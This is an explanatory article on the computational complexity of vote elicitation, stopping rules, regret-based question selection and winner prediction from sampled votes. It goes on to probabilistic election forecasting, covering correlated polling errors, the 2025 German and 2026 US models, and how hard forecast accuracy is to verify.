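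| Rule | Whole ballots missing | Single comparisons missing |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality, veto, Borda, Maximin, Bucklin | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Copeland | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Cup | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| STV | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

Walsh lists Copeland as easy for both types of question, citing Conitzer and Sandholm, but their proof covers only missing ballots. The difficulty arises when we know that a voter prefers *h* to *d*. In the worst case for *h*, that voter might rank a third candidate *x* above *h*, which hurts *h*, or below *d*, which helps *d*, but not both. Under Borda, either choice changes the gap between *h* and *d* by one point, so either will do. Under Copeland, the effect depends on whether the choice alters the result of a head-to-head contest, which depends on all the other ballots.

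Walsh found that, for the cup rule with weighted voters and fine elicitation, deciding whether to stop is hard with four or more candidates. He extends his earlier three-candidate tournament with a final against D, who is sure to beat A and B but might lose to C. D is therefore certain to win unless C can reach the final and win it, and determining whether C can do so requires solving a Partition problem.

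With only three candidates, deciding when to stop is easy under the cup rule. Suppose A plays B and the winner plays C. A is certain to win only if A is sure to beat both B and C, and the same condition applies to B with A and C as opponents. C is certain to win only if neither A nor B could beat both of the other candidates. We can check each condition by ranking one candidate as high or as low as possible on every ballot.

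Deciding when to stop can also become easier if preferences are single-peaked along a known order. In an earlier survey, Walsh gives a simple test for the Condorcet winner. The test takes the leftmost and rightmost candidates who could still be each voter's favourite. If the median of the leftmost favourites is also the median of the rightmost ones, that candidate is certain to be the Condorcet winner. For example, suppose five voters' favourites lie in the ranges 1–2, 2–4, 3, 3 and 5 on a scale of five candidates. Both medians are 3, so candidate 3 is certain to win although two favourites are still unknown. The test also works for the cup rule, which always elects a Condorcet winner, but deciding when to stop remains hard for STV with weighted votes and three or more candidates.

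### The link between stopping and evaluation

If every completion of the known answers has a positive probability, the organiser can stop exactly when some candidate's probability of winning is 1. A fast method for the evaluation problem would therefore also give a fast stopping test, so if the stopping problem is hard, the evaluation problem is hard too.

The converse is false. Under plurality with equal weights, the organiser can decide whether to stop by comparing the leader's margin with the number of missing ballots, but computing the exact probability can be #P-hard. Similarly, under the cup rule with three candidates and weighted voters, deciding whether to stop is easy, but deciding whether C has any chance is NP-hard.

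Deciding when to stop is also related to manipulation, because the missing voters can cast the same ballots as a coalition. Walsh points out that this creates a conflict, since we may want manipulation to be hard and stopping to be easy. If a rule is easy for a coalition to manipulate, it is also easy to decide when to stop collecting whole ballots under that rule.

### Which voters should the organiser ask?

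Conitzer and Sandholm also asked whether some set of at most *k* ballots would be enough to prove who won. They proved that this is NP-complete for approval voting, Borda, Copeland and Maximin, even if the organiser correctly guesses every ballot in advance. It is easy under plurality, because the organiser can ask the winner's supporters first and then, if necessary, one supporter of each rival in turn.

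The proof for approval voting uses exact covers. The example again has nine items in a 3 × 3 grid, with the three rows and three columns as the triples. The candidates are the items and *w*. Six voters each approve *w* and the items in one triple, and two voters approve only *w*. Can five of the eight ballots prove that *w* wins?

If the organiser asks the two voters who approve only *w* and the three voters for the rows, *w* has five approvals and each item has one. With three ballots left, *w*'s lead of four is safe. If the organiser instead asks the voters for two rows and one column, an item that appears twice has two approvals and could still catch up. In general, the chosen triples have to form an exact cover.

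If weights and the cost of asking differ between voters, the problem is NP-complete even with two candidates. It becomes harder still when the organiser has only a probability distribution over each ballot and can choose each voter based on earlier answers. For this case, Conitzer and Sandholm proved that under approval voting it is PSPACE-hard to decide whether some plan finds the winner within *k* questions with at least a given probability. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. It contains NP, and most researchers believe it is larger.

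The probability in this result is the chance of becoming certain of the winner within *k* questions, not an allowed chance of naming the wrong one. The ballots collected must be enough to prove the result to an outsider who doesn't know the distribution. Conitzer and Sandholm left it to future work to study plans that are correct only with high probability.

Choosing voters in the light of earlier answers can also give those voters information. In one of Conitzer and Sandholm's examples, three people vote by approval:

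- voter 1 approves either only *a* or only *c*
- voter 2 approves either only *c* or both *b* and *c*
- voter 3 values a win for *a* at 1, for *b* at 1/4 and for *c* at 0

Under the fastest plan, the organiser asks voter 1 first, then voter 2 if the answer was *c* and voter 3 otherwise. If voter 3 is asked last, the first two ballots must have been *c* alone and *b* with *c*, because otherwise the election would already be over. Voter 3 can then force a tie between *b* and *c* by insincerely approving *b* as well as *a*. If all three voted at once, voter 3 would do better to approve only *a*. To prevent this manipulation, the organiser must hide how many people have already voted. With fine elicitation, the order of each voter's questions must also depend only on that voter's own answers.

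### Regret as a reason to stop

A probability of winning doesn't show how much is lost if the organiser picks the wrong candidate. Lu and Boutilier, in *Vote Elicitation with Probabilistic Preference Models* (2011), measure this loss by regret, the number of points by which the chosen candidate falls short of the winner. The candidate with the highest expected score minimises average regret. They focus on maximum regret, the largest shortfall in any completion of the votes, which needs no distribution. The organiser can propose the candidate with the smallest maximum regret and stop asking voters once that regret is low enough.

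In the example with nine voters, A's maximum regret is four votes after four answers, because B could get all five remaining votes and win by 6 to 2. The maximum falls to two after five answers and zero after six. A's expected regret is only 0.19 votes after four answers and 0.05 after five. After five answers, A has a 12.5% chance of not winning outright, but most of these cases are ties.

A candidate whose maximum regret is zero wins or ties in every completion. *Preference elicitation and robust winner determination for single- and multi-winner social choice* (Lu and Boutilier, 2019) concludes that computing maximum regret is at least as hard as finding a necessary winner, and is therefore hard for Copeland with partial rankings. The paper gives polynomial-time algorithms for scoring rules, Maximin and Bucklin.

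### Choosing the next question

Lu and Boutilier choose questions by looking at the proposed winner *a* and the rival *w* who could beat *a* by the most. They ask the question whose most favourable answer would reduce this possible lead the most. Suppose ten candidates compete under Borda, and each voter has named their top three. The next question asks one voter for their fourth choice:

- If the voter has named neither *a* nor *w*, the worst case puts *w* fourth and *a* last. Learning that *a* is fourth reduces *w*'s possible lead by seven points.
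- If the voter has named *w* but not *a*, learning that *a* is fourth reduces it by six points.
- If the voter has named *a* but not *w*, learning that someone other than *w* is fourth reduces it by one point.
- If the voter has named both, the answer makes no difference.

This method considers only the best possible answer, however unlikely. With a probability distribution, the organiser can instead average over the possible answers. Suppose A leads B by one vote with two voters left. Voter X chooses B with probability 1/2 and voter Y with probability 1/10, so B wins with probability 0.05. If the organiser asks Y first, Y chooses A with probability 0.9, which settles the election, so the expected number of questions is 1.1. Asking X first takes 1.5 questions on average, so it is better to start with Y, whose answer is easier to predict.

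Entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, leads to the same choice here. The entropy of the result is 0.29 bits before the question. It falls to 0.10 on average after asking Y, but only to 0.23 after asking X. For elections in which voters rate the candidates, Lu and Boutilier describe methods by Dery and colleagues that choose questions by entropy or by the candidates' current probabilities of winning. The thesis *Preference Elicitation for Group Decisions Using Voting Theory* describes a method that updates the distribution of ratings after each answer. The thesis also discusses stopping early with a winner at a chosen confidence level, or with a short list that contains the winner.

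Questions also differ in how much effort they take. *A Cost-Effective Framework for Preference Elicitation and Aggregation* estimates this effort for different types of question from experiments with online workers, then repeatedly picks the question with the most benefit for its effort, within a budget.

### How many questions can this save?

Lu and Boutilier cite a proof by Conitzer and Sandholm that, in the worst case, finding the Borda winner with certainty requires voters to communicate nearly their entire rankings. This would be true even with unlimited computing power. Typical elections need much less communication.

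Lu and Boutilier looked for the smallest *k* such that asking every voter once for their top *k* candidates is usually enough. They draw random profiles from the distribution, keep only the top *k* of each ranking, and check how often the smallest maximum regret is acceptable. For *m* candidates, Hoeffding's inequality shows that

*t* ≥ ln(2(*m*−2)/η) / (2ξ²)

profiles are enough to estimate this frequency to within ξ for every *k* at once, with probability at least 1 − η. With ten candidates, an error of 0.01 and 95% confidence, this gives 28,842 profiles.

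The experiments used Borda and only 100 random profiles per setting. With ten candidates, 100 voters and a Mallows model with φ = 0.6, asking voters for their top four candidates kept maximum regret to at most 0.6 points per voter in 90 of the 100 profiles. Reducing it to zero took about the top six. Yet the candidate with the smallest maximum regret was nearly always the true winner even when voters had named only their first choice. Most of the extra questions therefore ruled out unlikely completions of the rankings without leading to a better candidate.

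Completely random rankings were harder, and a good guarantee required each voter's top five to seven choices. But with only the top two choices from each voter, the true regret was below half a point per voter in 97 of 100 profiles.

Two sets of real rankings gave similar results. For groups of 100 people ranking ten kinds of sushi, each person's top five choices were usually enough to identify a winner with certainty. For groups of 50 ballots from Dublin North's 12-candidate election in 2002, the top seven choices almost always limited maximum regret to half a point per voter. The Dublin test used only the 3,662 complete ballots out of 43,942, and voters who rank every candidate may not be typical.

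Other methods also reduce the number of questions. Lu and Boutilier report that Kalech and colleagues asked every voter for their next favourite candidate in each round until a winner was certain. In small elections, this reduced the number of candidates that voters had to rank by up to 10–40%. *Preference Elicitation as Average-Case Sorting* (2021) reduces the number of comparisons needed to learn one voter's full ranking of *m* candidates. Ordinary sorting takes a number proportional to *m* log *m*, but if the ranking comes from a known Mallows model, a number proportional to *m* is enough on average.

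The form of the ballot can matter as much as the number of voters. Garg, Gelauff and colleagues (2019) studied participatory budgeting elections in several US cities in *Who is in Your Top Three?*. In one setting, asking 400 voters for their favourite gave an 80% chance of identifying the candidate who would win with an unlimited number of similar voters. Asking each voter for two favourites raised that chance to 99.9%.

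Their theory explains how a small change in the ballot can have such a large effect. Suppose each voter approves *i* but not *j* with probability *p*, and *j* but not *i* with a smaller probability *q*. After *N* voters, the chance that *j* is ahead of *i* is at most

(1 − *p* − *q* + 2√(*pq*))^*N*.

With *p* = 0.3, *q* = 0.2 and 400 voters, this limit is 1.7%. If a different ballot raises *p* to 0.35, the limit falls to 0.02%.

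*Query-Based Committee Selection* (Zimet, Alouf-Heffetz and Talmon, 2026) compared questions to ask voters when choosing a committee by Borda scores within a fixed budget. The best method repeatedly asked voters to split a group of candidates into a preferred part and the rest. An equal split can reveal more than asking for a favourite, because with eight candidates it has 70 possible answers instead of eight.

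The comparison depends on how much mental effort each question is assumed to take, and Zimet and colleagues consider several formulas for this. With four candidates, one formula assigns an effort of 1 to naming a favourite and 2 to splitting the candidates into halves, while another assigns 7.5 and 8. The study tested these formulas in simulations, not on real voters.

### Does hard evaluation prevent good elicitation?

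An organiser who wants to stop at a 95% chance of being right can use a Monte Carlo estimate of the leader's probability of winning, since the exact value can be #P-hard to compute. At each check, the organiser can estimate the probability from random completions of the known answers and stop if the estimate is at least 0.96.

Repeated checks require more draws, because any of the estimates could be wrong. By Hoeffding's inequality, 49,518 draws per check are enough to keep all the estimates from 100 checks within 0.01 of the true probabilities with 99% confidence. If all the estimates are that close, the organiser stops only when the leader's true probability is at least 0.95. The total risk of naming the wrong winner is at most 5% from the missing answers plus 1% from the sampling, however the organiser chose the questions.

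This works even for STV, where a stopping rule that tolerates no error has to solve an NP-hard problem. A single missing ballot might change the winner in only one of its *m*! possible rankings. Random draws would almost certainly miss that ranking, but if all rankings are equally likely, that ranking adds almost nothing to the risk of naming the wrong winner.

Sampling requires drawing completions that agree with the answers so far. This is easy if voters are independent and give whole ballots, because the organiser only has to draw the missing ballots. It can be difficult if they instead answer single comparisons, and Lu and Boutilier describe the updated distributions as generally intractable. Finding the best plan of questions is also hard, but their experiments show that simple methods can save many questions.

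A tolerated risk of 5% is meaningful only if the distribution is accurate. In the example with nine voters, suppose B's supporters reply more slowly, so that the last three voters each choose B with probability 0.8 and A otherwise. A's chance of winning outright after six answers is then 0.49, not 0.97. A's maximum regret is zero in both cases, because B can at most tie with A.

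## What does this have to do with forecasting real elections?

A forecast that a coalition has a 73% chance of a majority is an answer to the evaluation problem, with parties in place of candidates and a majority in place of a win. Forecasters usually describe the distribution by vote shares instead of individual ballots, and they estimate the probability by simulating the election thousands of times. The difficult part is choosing the distribution; computation is seldom a problem because a computer can count each simulated election almost instantly.

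### From one poll to a probability

In the simplest case, a forecast needs only one poll, as *KOALA* (Bauer, Bender and colleagues, 2018) shows for the 2013 German election. Just before election day, a poll of 1,995 people put the governing Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) at 40% and their coalition partner, the liberal FDP, at 5%. Parties with less than 5% normally get no seats. If the FDP reached 5%, the coalition would have 45 of the 90 percentage points held by parties in parliament, exactly half. If it fell short, the Christian Democrats would have 40 of 85, or 47%.

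Bauer and colleagues draw 10,000 sets of vote shares from a distribution centred on the poll, with a spread that reflects its sample size. They then use the electoral rules to work out how many seats each party would win in each draw. The coalition had a majority in 2,633 of the 10,000 draws, giving it an estimated probability of 26%. On election day the FDP missed the threshold.

This calculation ignores any change of opinion before the election and any bias in the poll. Adding polls helps less than it would if they were independent, because German polling firms' results are correlated. Bauer and colleagues therefore count two polls of 1,500 and 2,000 people as one poll of 2,341.

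### The 2025 forecast for Germany

Germans cast one vote for a party and one for a local candidate. Erfort, Stoetzer and colleagues (2025), in *The Zweitstimme Forecast for the German Federal Election 2025*, simulate both:

1. They predict each party's national share from its previous result, its polls about seven months before the election, and whether it holds the chancellorship. All post-war federal elections serve as data.
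2. They combine this prediction with current polls, correcting for each firm's tendency to favour certain parties. The model lets support drift at random between the polls and election day.
3. They draw 10,000 sets of national shares.
4. For each draw, they scale every party's last result in each of the 299 districts by its national change. If the CDU/CSU rises from 24.2% to 29.7% nationally, its 20.2% in one Potsdam district becomes 24.8%. A regression then predicts the votes for local candidates.
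5. They remove parties that have less than 5% of the vote and fewer than three district wins, and check which coalitions have a majority.

About three weeks before the election, the draws gave these probabilities:

| Coalition | Probability of a majority |
|---|---|
| CDU/CSU and Greens | 49% |
| CDU/CSU and Social Democrats (SPD) | 73% |
| CDU/CSU and the far-right AfD | 94% |
| CDU/CSU, Greens and SPD | 100% |

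The CDU/CSU and SPD went on to win 328 of the 630 seats. The forecast was badly wrong about one party, the left-wing Linke, which it gave 4.1% of the vote and a 13% chance of entering parliament. The party won 8.8%. With 10,000 draws, simulation error is at most about one percentage point, so an exact calculation would have made almost no difference. The distribution itself put very little probability on such a result, and the range to which it gave a 5/6 probability ended at 5.3%. Erfort and colleagues had warned that their model does not account for late changes in a campaign, and that their previous forecast had missed a late surge by the SPD.

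### Why voters cannot be treated as independent

Most results on the evaluation problem assume that voters are independent, which can make a forecast badly wrong. Suppose there are two candidates, and each voter backs A with probability 0.51. The last column of this table adds the same random error to every voter's probability. The error has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of two percentage points.

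| Voters | A's chance if voters are independent | A's chance with a shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,001 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 10,001 | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| 100,001 | almost 1 | 0.69 |

With 100,001 independent voters, A loses about once in eight billion elections because individual voters' deviations cancel out, but an error shared by all voters remains however many people vote. In a large electorate, A wins unless that error lowers everyone's probability of voting for A by more than one percentage point, and A's chance of winning is then 0.69.

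The correlation between any two voters' choices here is only 0.0016, whereas hardness proofs use perfectly correlated votes. Even so, a candidate who would be certain to win if voters chose independently becomes only a moderate favorite.

If votes were independent and we already knew each person's probabilities, polls would also be useless, because learning how 1,000 people voted would not change our predictions about anyone else. Polls are informative because people's choices depend on common influences that we don't know in advance.

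The exact algorithms can handle a shared error. For any given value of the error, the voters are independent again, so a program can compute A's probability for many values and take a weighted average. But the result depends on the assumed size of the error, which more precise computation can't determine. With 100,001 voters, A's chance of winning is 0.84 if the error has a standard deviation of one point and 0.63 if the standard deviation is three points.

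### Shared errors in the 2026 forecasts

The same problem arises between seats. Before the United States midterm elections of November 2026, the polling site FiftyPlusOne published a forecast for 470 House and Senate races, explained in *How the FiftyPlusOne 2026 election model works*. It combines three forecasts of each race:

- one from polls
- one from "fundamentals", such as past results, incumbency and fundraising
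- one from the ratings of professional analysts

The model weights each type of forecast according to how far that type has missed in the past. Most House districts have no public polls, so the model estimates what a poll there would show from national polls and the district's vote in the last presidential election.

The polling part then adds several sources of error. As of late July, the national shift, which affects every seat, had a margin of error of about four points. Each race could also move separately by about five points, and House seats without polls had a further range of about nine points. The full model simulates the election thousands of times, with similar seats sharing errors.

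This makes it possible to estimate the chance of a combined result. Morris reported in *Democrats strongly favored to take the House, Senate tilts Democratic* that, when the forecast launched, Democrats won both chambers in just over 50% of the simulations and Republicans won both in less than 12%. Multiplying the separate probabilities for the two chambers would have been wrong, because a party that has a good year in the House usually has one in the Senate too.

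Nate Silver, whose midterm model ran 40,000 simulations for each update, warns against forecasting races separately and then simulating them as if they were unrelated. In 2016, for example, Republicans beat their polls almost everywhere. He finds the correlation between races weaker in midterms than in presidential elections, because each race has different candidates. The Argument's *Split Ticket 2026 Midterms Model* includes errors shared within demographic groups, within states and across the country.

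Correlated polling errors can make a sweep much more likely. Suppose seven races are exact toss-ups. If they are independent, the chance that the same party wins all seven is 2/128, or 1.6%. Now suppose each race's error is the sum of a shared national error and an independent local one, both normally distributed with the same standard deviation. Every number of wins from zero to seven is then equally likely, so the chance of a sweep is 2/8, or 25%. In the 2024 US presidential election, the polls were close in seven swing states, and Donald Trump won them all.

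### Predicting the winner from a sample of votes

Exit polls and audits pose a different problem because the votes already exist and only the choice of which ones to look at is random. They need no distribution over profiles, but the sample must be large enough to show who won.

If one vote could change the winner, we would have to look at every vote. Bhattacharyya and Dey (2015), in *Sample Complexity for Winner Prediction in Elections*, therefore assume that the margin of victory is at least a fraction ε of the votes. They ask how many votes we must sample to name the winner with probability at least 1 − δ. For a fixed number of candidates, the answer does not depend on the number of voters under any common rule. The rules differ in how the sample grows with the number of candidates, *m*:

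| Rule | Sample size, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Plurality, *k*-approval with fixed *k*, plurality with runoff | log(1/δ)/ε² |
| Borda, approval, Maximin, Bucklin | log(*m*/δ)/ε² |
| Copeland | at most log³(*m*/δ)/ε² |
| STV | at most *m*²(*m* + log(1/δ))/ε² |

*Sampling-Based Winner Prediction in District-Based Elections* (Dey, Kar and Sanyal, 2022) shows that, under plurality, 3 ln(2/δ)/ε² random votes are enough to bring every candidate's share in the sample within ε of the true share with probability at least 1 − δ. In a 55–45 race, 5% of the votes would have to change to erase the lead, so ε is 0.05. For 95% confidence, the bound is 4,427 votes, whether the electorate has a million people or a billion. With only two candidates, about 270 votes are enough by the normal approximation.

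The factor 1/ε² is unavoidable, because predicting a two-candidate race is as hard as telling a coin that lands heads 55% of the time from one that lands heads 45% of the time. If the margin is unknown, we can estimate it from a sample too. *Estimating the Margin of Victory of an Election using Sampling* (2015) gives efficient methods for this, even for Maximin and Copeland, where computing the margin exactly is NP-hard.

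Elections decided by districts require far larger samples of votes, because a party may have a narrow lead in the number of districts and narrow leads within them. Dey and colleagues sample districts at random and then votes within each one, so the total number of sampled votes grows roughly as 1/ε⁴. Their guarantee is only of theoretical interest for ordinary margins, since their formulas require about 330 billion sampled votes with ε = 0.05 and 95% confidence.

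The bounds also allow for a slightly biased sample. If the bias can shift any group's share of the sample by at most γ, then ε − γ replaces ε. In a 51–49 race, a bias of half a point quadruples the required sample size. A bias of one point can make the two candidates look equally popular, and then no sample is large enough. This bias is the shared polling error discussed earlier, which interviewing more people does not remove.

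### Which rule to apply to the sample

Applying the election's own voting rule to the sample isn't always the best way to predict the result. In *Can We Predict the Election Outcome from Sampled Votes?*, Micha and Shah try to predict the whole order of finish from *k* of the *n* votes, without assuming a large margin. They prove that for every positional scoring rule except plurality and veto, there are elections in which no scoring rule gives the right order when applied to *k* of the votes, whichever votes are sampled. The proof requires one of *n* and *k* to be even and the other odd and, for rules such as Borda, at least seven candidates. It applies even when the sample is missing only one vote.

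A smaller example shows how this can happen. Five people vote under Borda:

- two rank *a* > *b* > *c* > *d*
- two rank *d* > *c* > *b* > *a*
- one ranks *a* > *c* > *b* > *d*

The opposite rankings cancel out, so the final order is *a*, *c*, *b*, *d*. Removing any one of the five ballots changes this order. Without the last voter, all four candidates tie. Without one of the first two voters, *c* comes first. Without one of the two who prefer *d*, *a* wins but *b* and *c* tie.

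In the worst case, the best way to predict a plurality or veto result from a sample of votes is to apply the same rule to the sample, although accuracy is still very low when there are many candidates. Typical elections can be much easier to predict. Micha and Shah simulated elections with 1,000 voters and five candidates. When the rankings came from a Mallows model with φ = 1/3, a 3% sample of the votes was enough to predict the order of all five candidates with at least 98% accuracy under every rule they tested. With completely random rankings, accuracy was never above 4%, compared with about 0.8% for a blind guess.

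In the random elections, applying plurality to a sample of 50 votes predicted the plurality order correctly 0.89% of the time. Applying the harmonic rule, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, … points for first, second, third place and so on, predicted it correctly 1.88% of the time. A rule that also counts lower places produces fewer ties in a small sample. With 500 votes, plurality was slightly better.

If we know the distribution, we should use it along with the sample. Suppose 101 people each independently choose A over B with probability 0.7, and the 25 we ask all choose B. A needs 51 of the other 76 votes and gets them with probability 0.75, so the best prediction is still A. In practice, 25 out of 25 answers for B would be a strong reason to doubt the 0.7.

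### Can anyone check the probabilities?

One election cannot show whether an 89% forecast was right. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, calculate how long it would take a good forecaster to build up a better record than a pundit who tosses a coin. A forecaster who is right 75% of the time is ahead after one election with probability 0.375, behind with probability 0.125, and otherwise level. To be ahead with 95% probability takes much longer:

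| Forecaster's accuracy | Presidential elections | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6 | 24 |
| 85% | 12 | 48 |
| 75% | 24 | 96 |
| 65% | 65 | 260 |
| 55% | 559 | 2,236 |

Telling two good forecasters apart is even harder. If the true probability is 0.89 in every election, a forecaster who always says 0.89 needs 2,588 years to score reliably better than one who always says 0.85.

Results from individual states add less evidence than one might expect. Suppose a forecaster calls *N* states in each of *T* elections, and the correlation between any two calls in the same year is ρ. If each call has variance σ², the variance of the forecaster's measured accuracy is

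σ²(1 − ρ)/(*NT*) + σ²ρ/*T*.

Adding states shrinks only the first term. With ρ = 0.2, 50 states provide as much information as 4.6 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would provide only as much as five.

The statistician Andrew Gelman replied in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024) that counting only right and wrong calls ignores most of the evidence. Forecasters also predict the margin, and nobody would have treated the 1984 landslide as a coin toss. Elliott Morris, then at the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, similarly argued that a coin-tossing pundit would get many safe states wrong, and suggested comparing forecasts with each state's previous result instead. The economist Rajiv Sethi proposed using each forecast to place bets in a prediction market, where he expected the coin-tosser to lose heavily.

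The national record only partly supports Gelman. By Grimmer and colleagues' figures, forecasts based on polls and those based on fundamentals both missed the two-party vote share by about one point on average from 2008 to 2020, while predicting 50% every time would have missed by 2.3 points. But over the eight elections from 1992 to 2020, fundamentals forecasts missed by an average of 2.1 points, compared with 2.35 for a constant 50%.

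Grimmer and colleagues accept that averaging polls is useful and that something can be learned about politics from the fundamentals. They object to the probabilities, which they think nobody can verify. Gelman agrees that accuracy alone cannot identify the best of several reasonable forecasts. It can rule out extreme ones, such as those that gave Hillary Clinton a 99% chance of winning in 2016. Her defeat was 30 times as likely under a forecast of 70% as under one of 99%, but only twice as likely as under one of 85%. Because calibration is so hard to check, Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020) warn in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* that forecasters' incentives may influence how much uncertainty they report.

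Congressional elections provide more data. FiftyPlusOne tested its model on past races, using only information available before each election, and the favourite lost in 83 of 2,129 forecasts. For the House, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) was 0.029, against 0.25 for a constant forecast of 50%. This is strong evidence that the model distinguishes safe seats from close ones, but weaker evidence for its forecasts of who will control the House, because the 1,959 House forecasts come from only five election years and forecasts for the same year share errors.

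### Where the complexity results matter for prediction

The exact methods are most useful for small committees with known members. Suppose a motion needs five of nine votes, and four members are certain to support it and three to oppose it. The other two support it with probabilities 0.6 and 0.3. If they decide independently, the motion passes with probability 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.72. If the less likely supporter votes yes only when the other does, the probability is 0.6. The voter-by-voter table extends the independent calculation to a whole parliament, if there are only a few options.

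Rules based on rankings require more information than most polls collect. Silver's model simulates the ranked-choice elections in Alaska and Maine, which use STV. Each simulated count is easy, but the forecaster needs probabilities for voters' later choices as well as their first. With many candidates, the forecaster has to describe these probabilities with a Mallows model or partial rankings, and computing a candidate's exact probability of winning can then be #P-hard even when simulation is practical.

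The question of a candidate's chance of winning comes up on election night, when part of the vote is known and reporters ask whether someone who is far behind can still win. Simulation estimates such small chances poorly. The exact chance is easy to compute under plurality, but not under Borda when rankings are only partly known.
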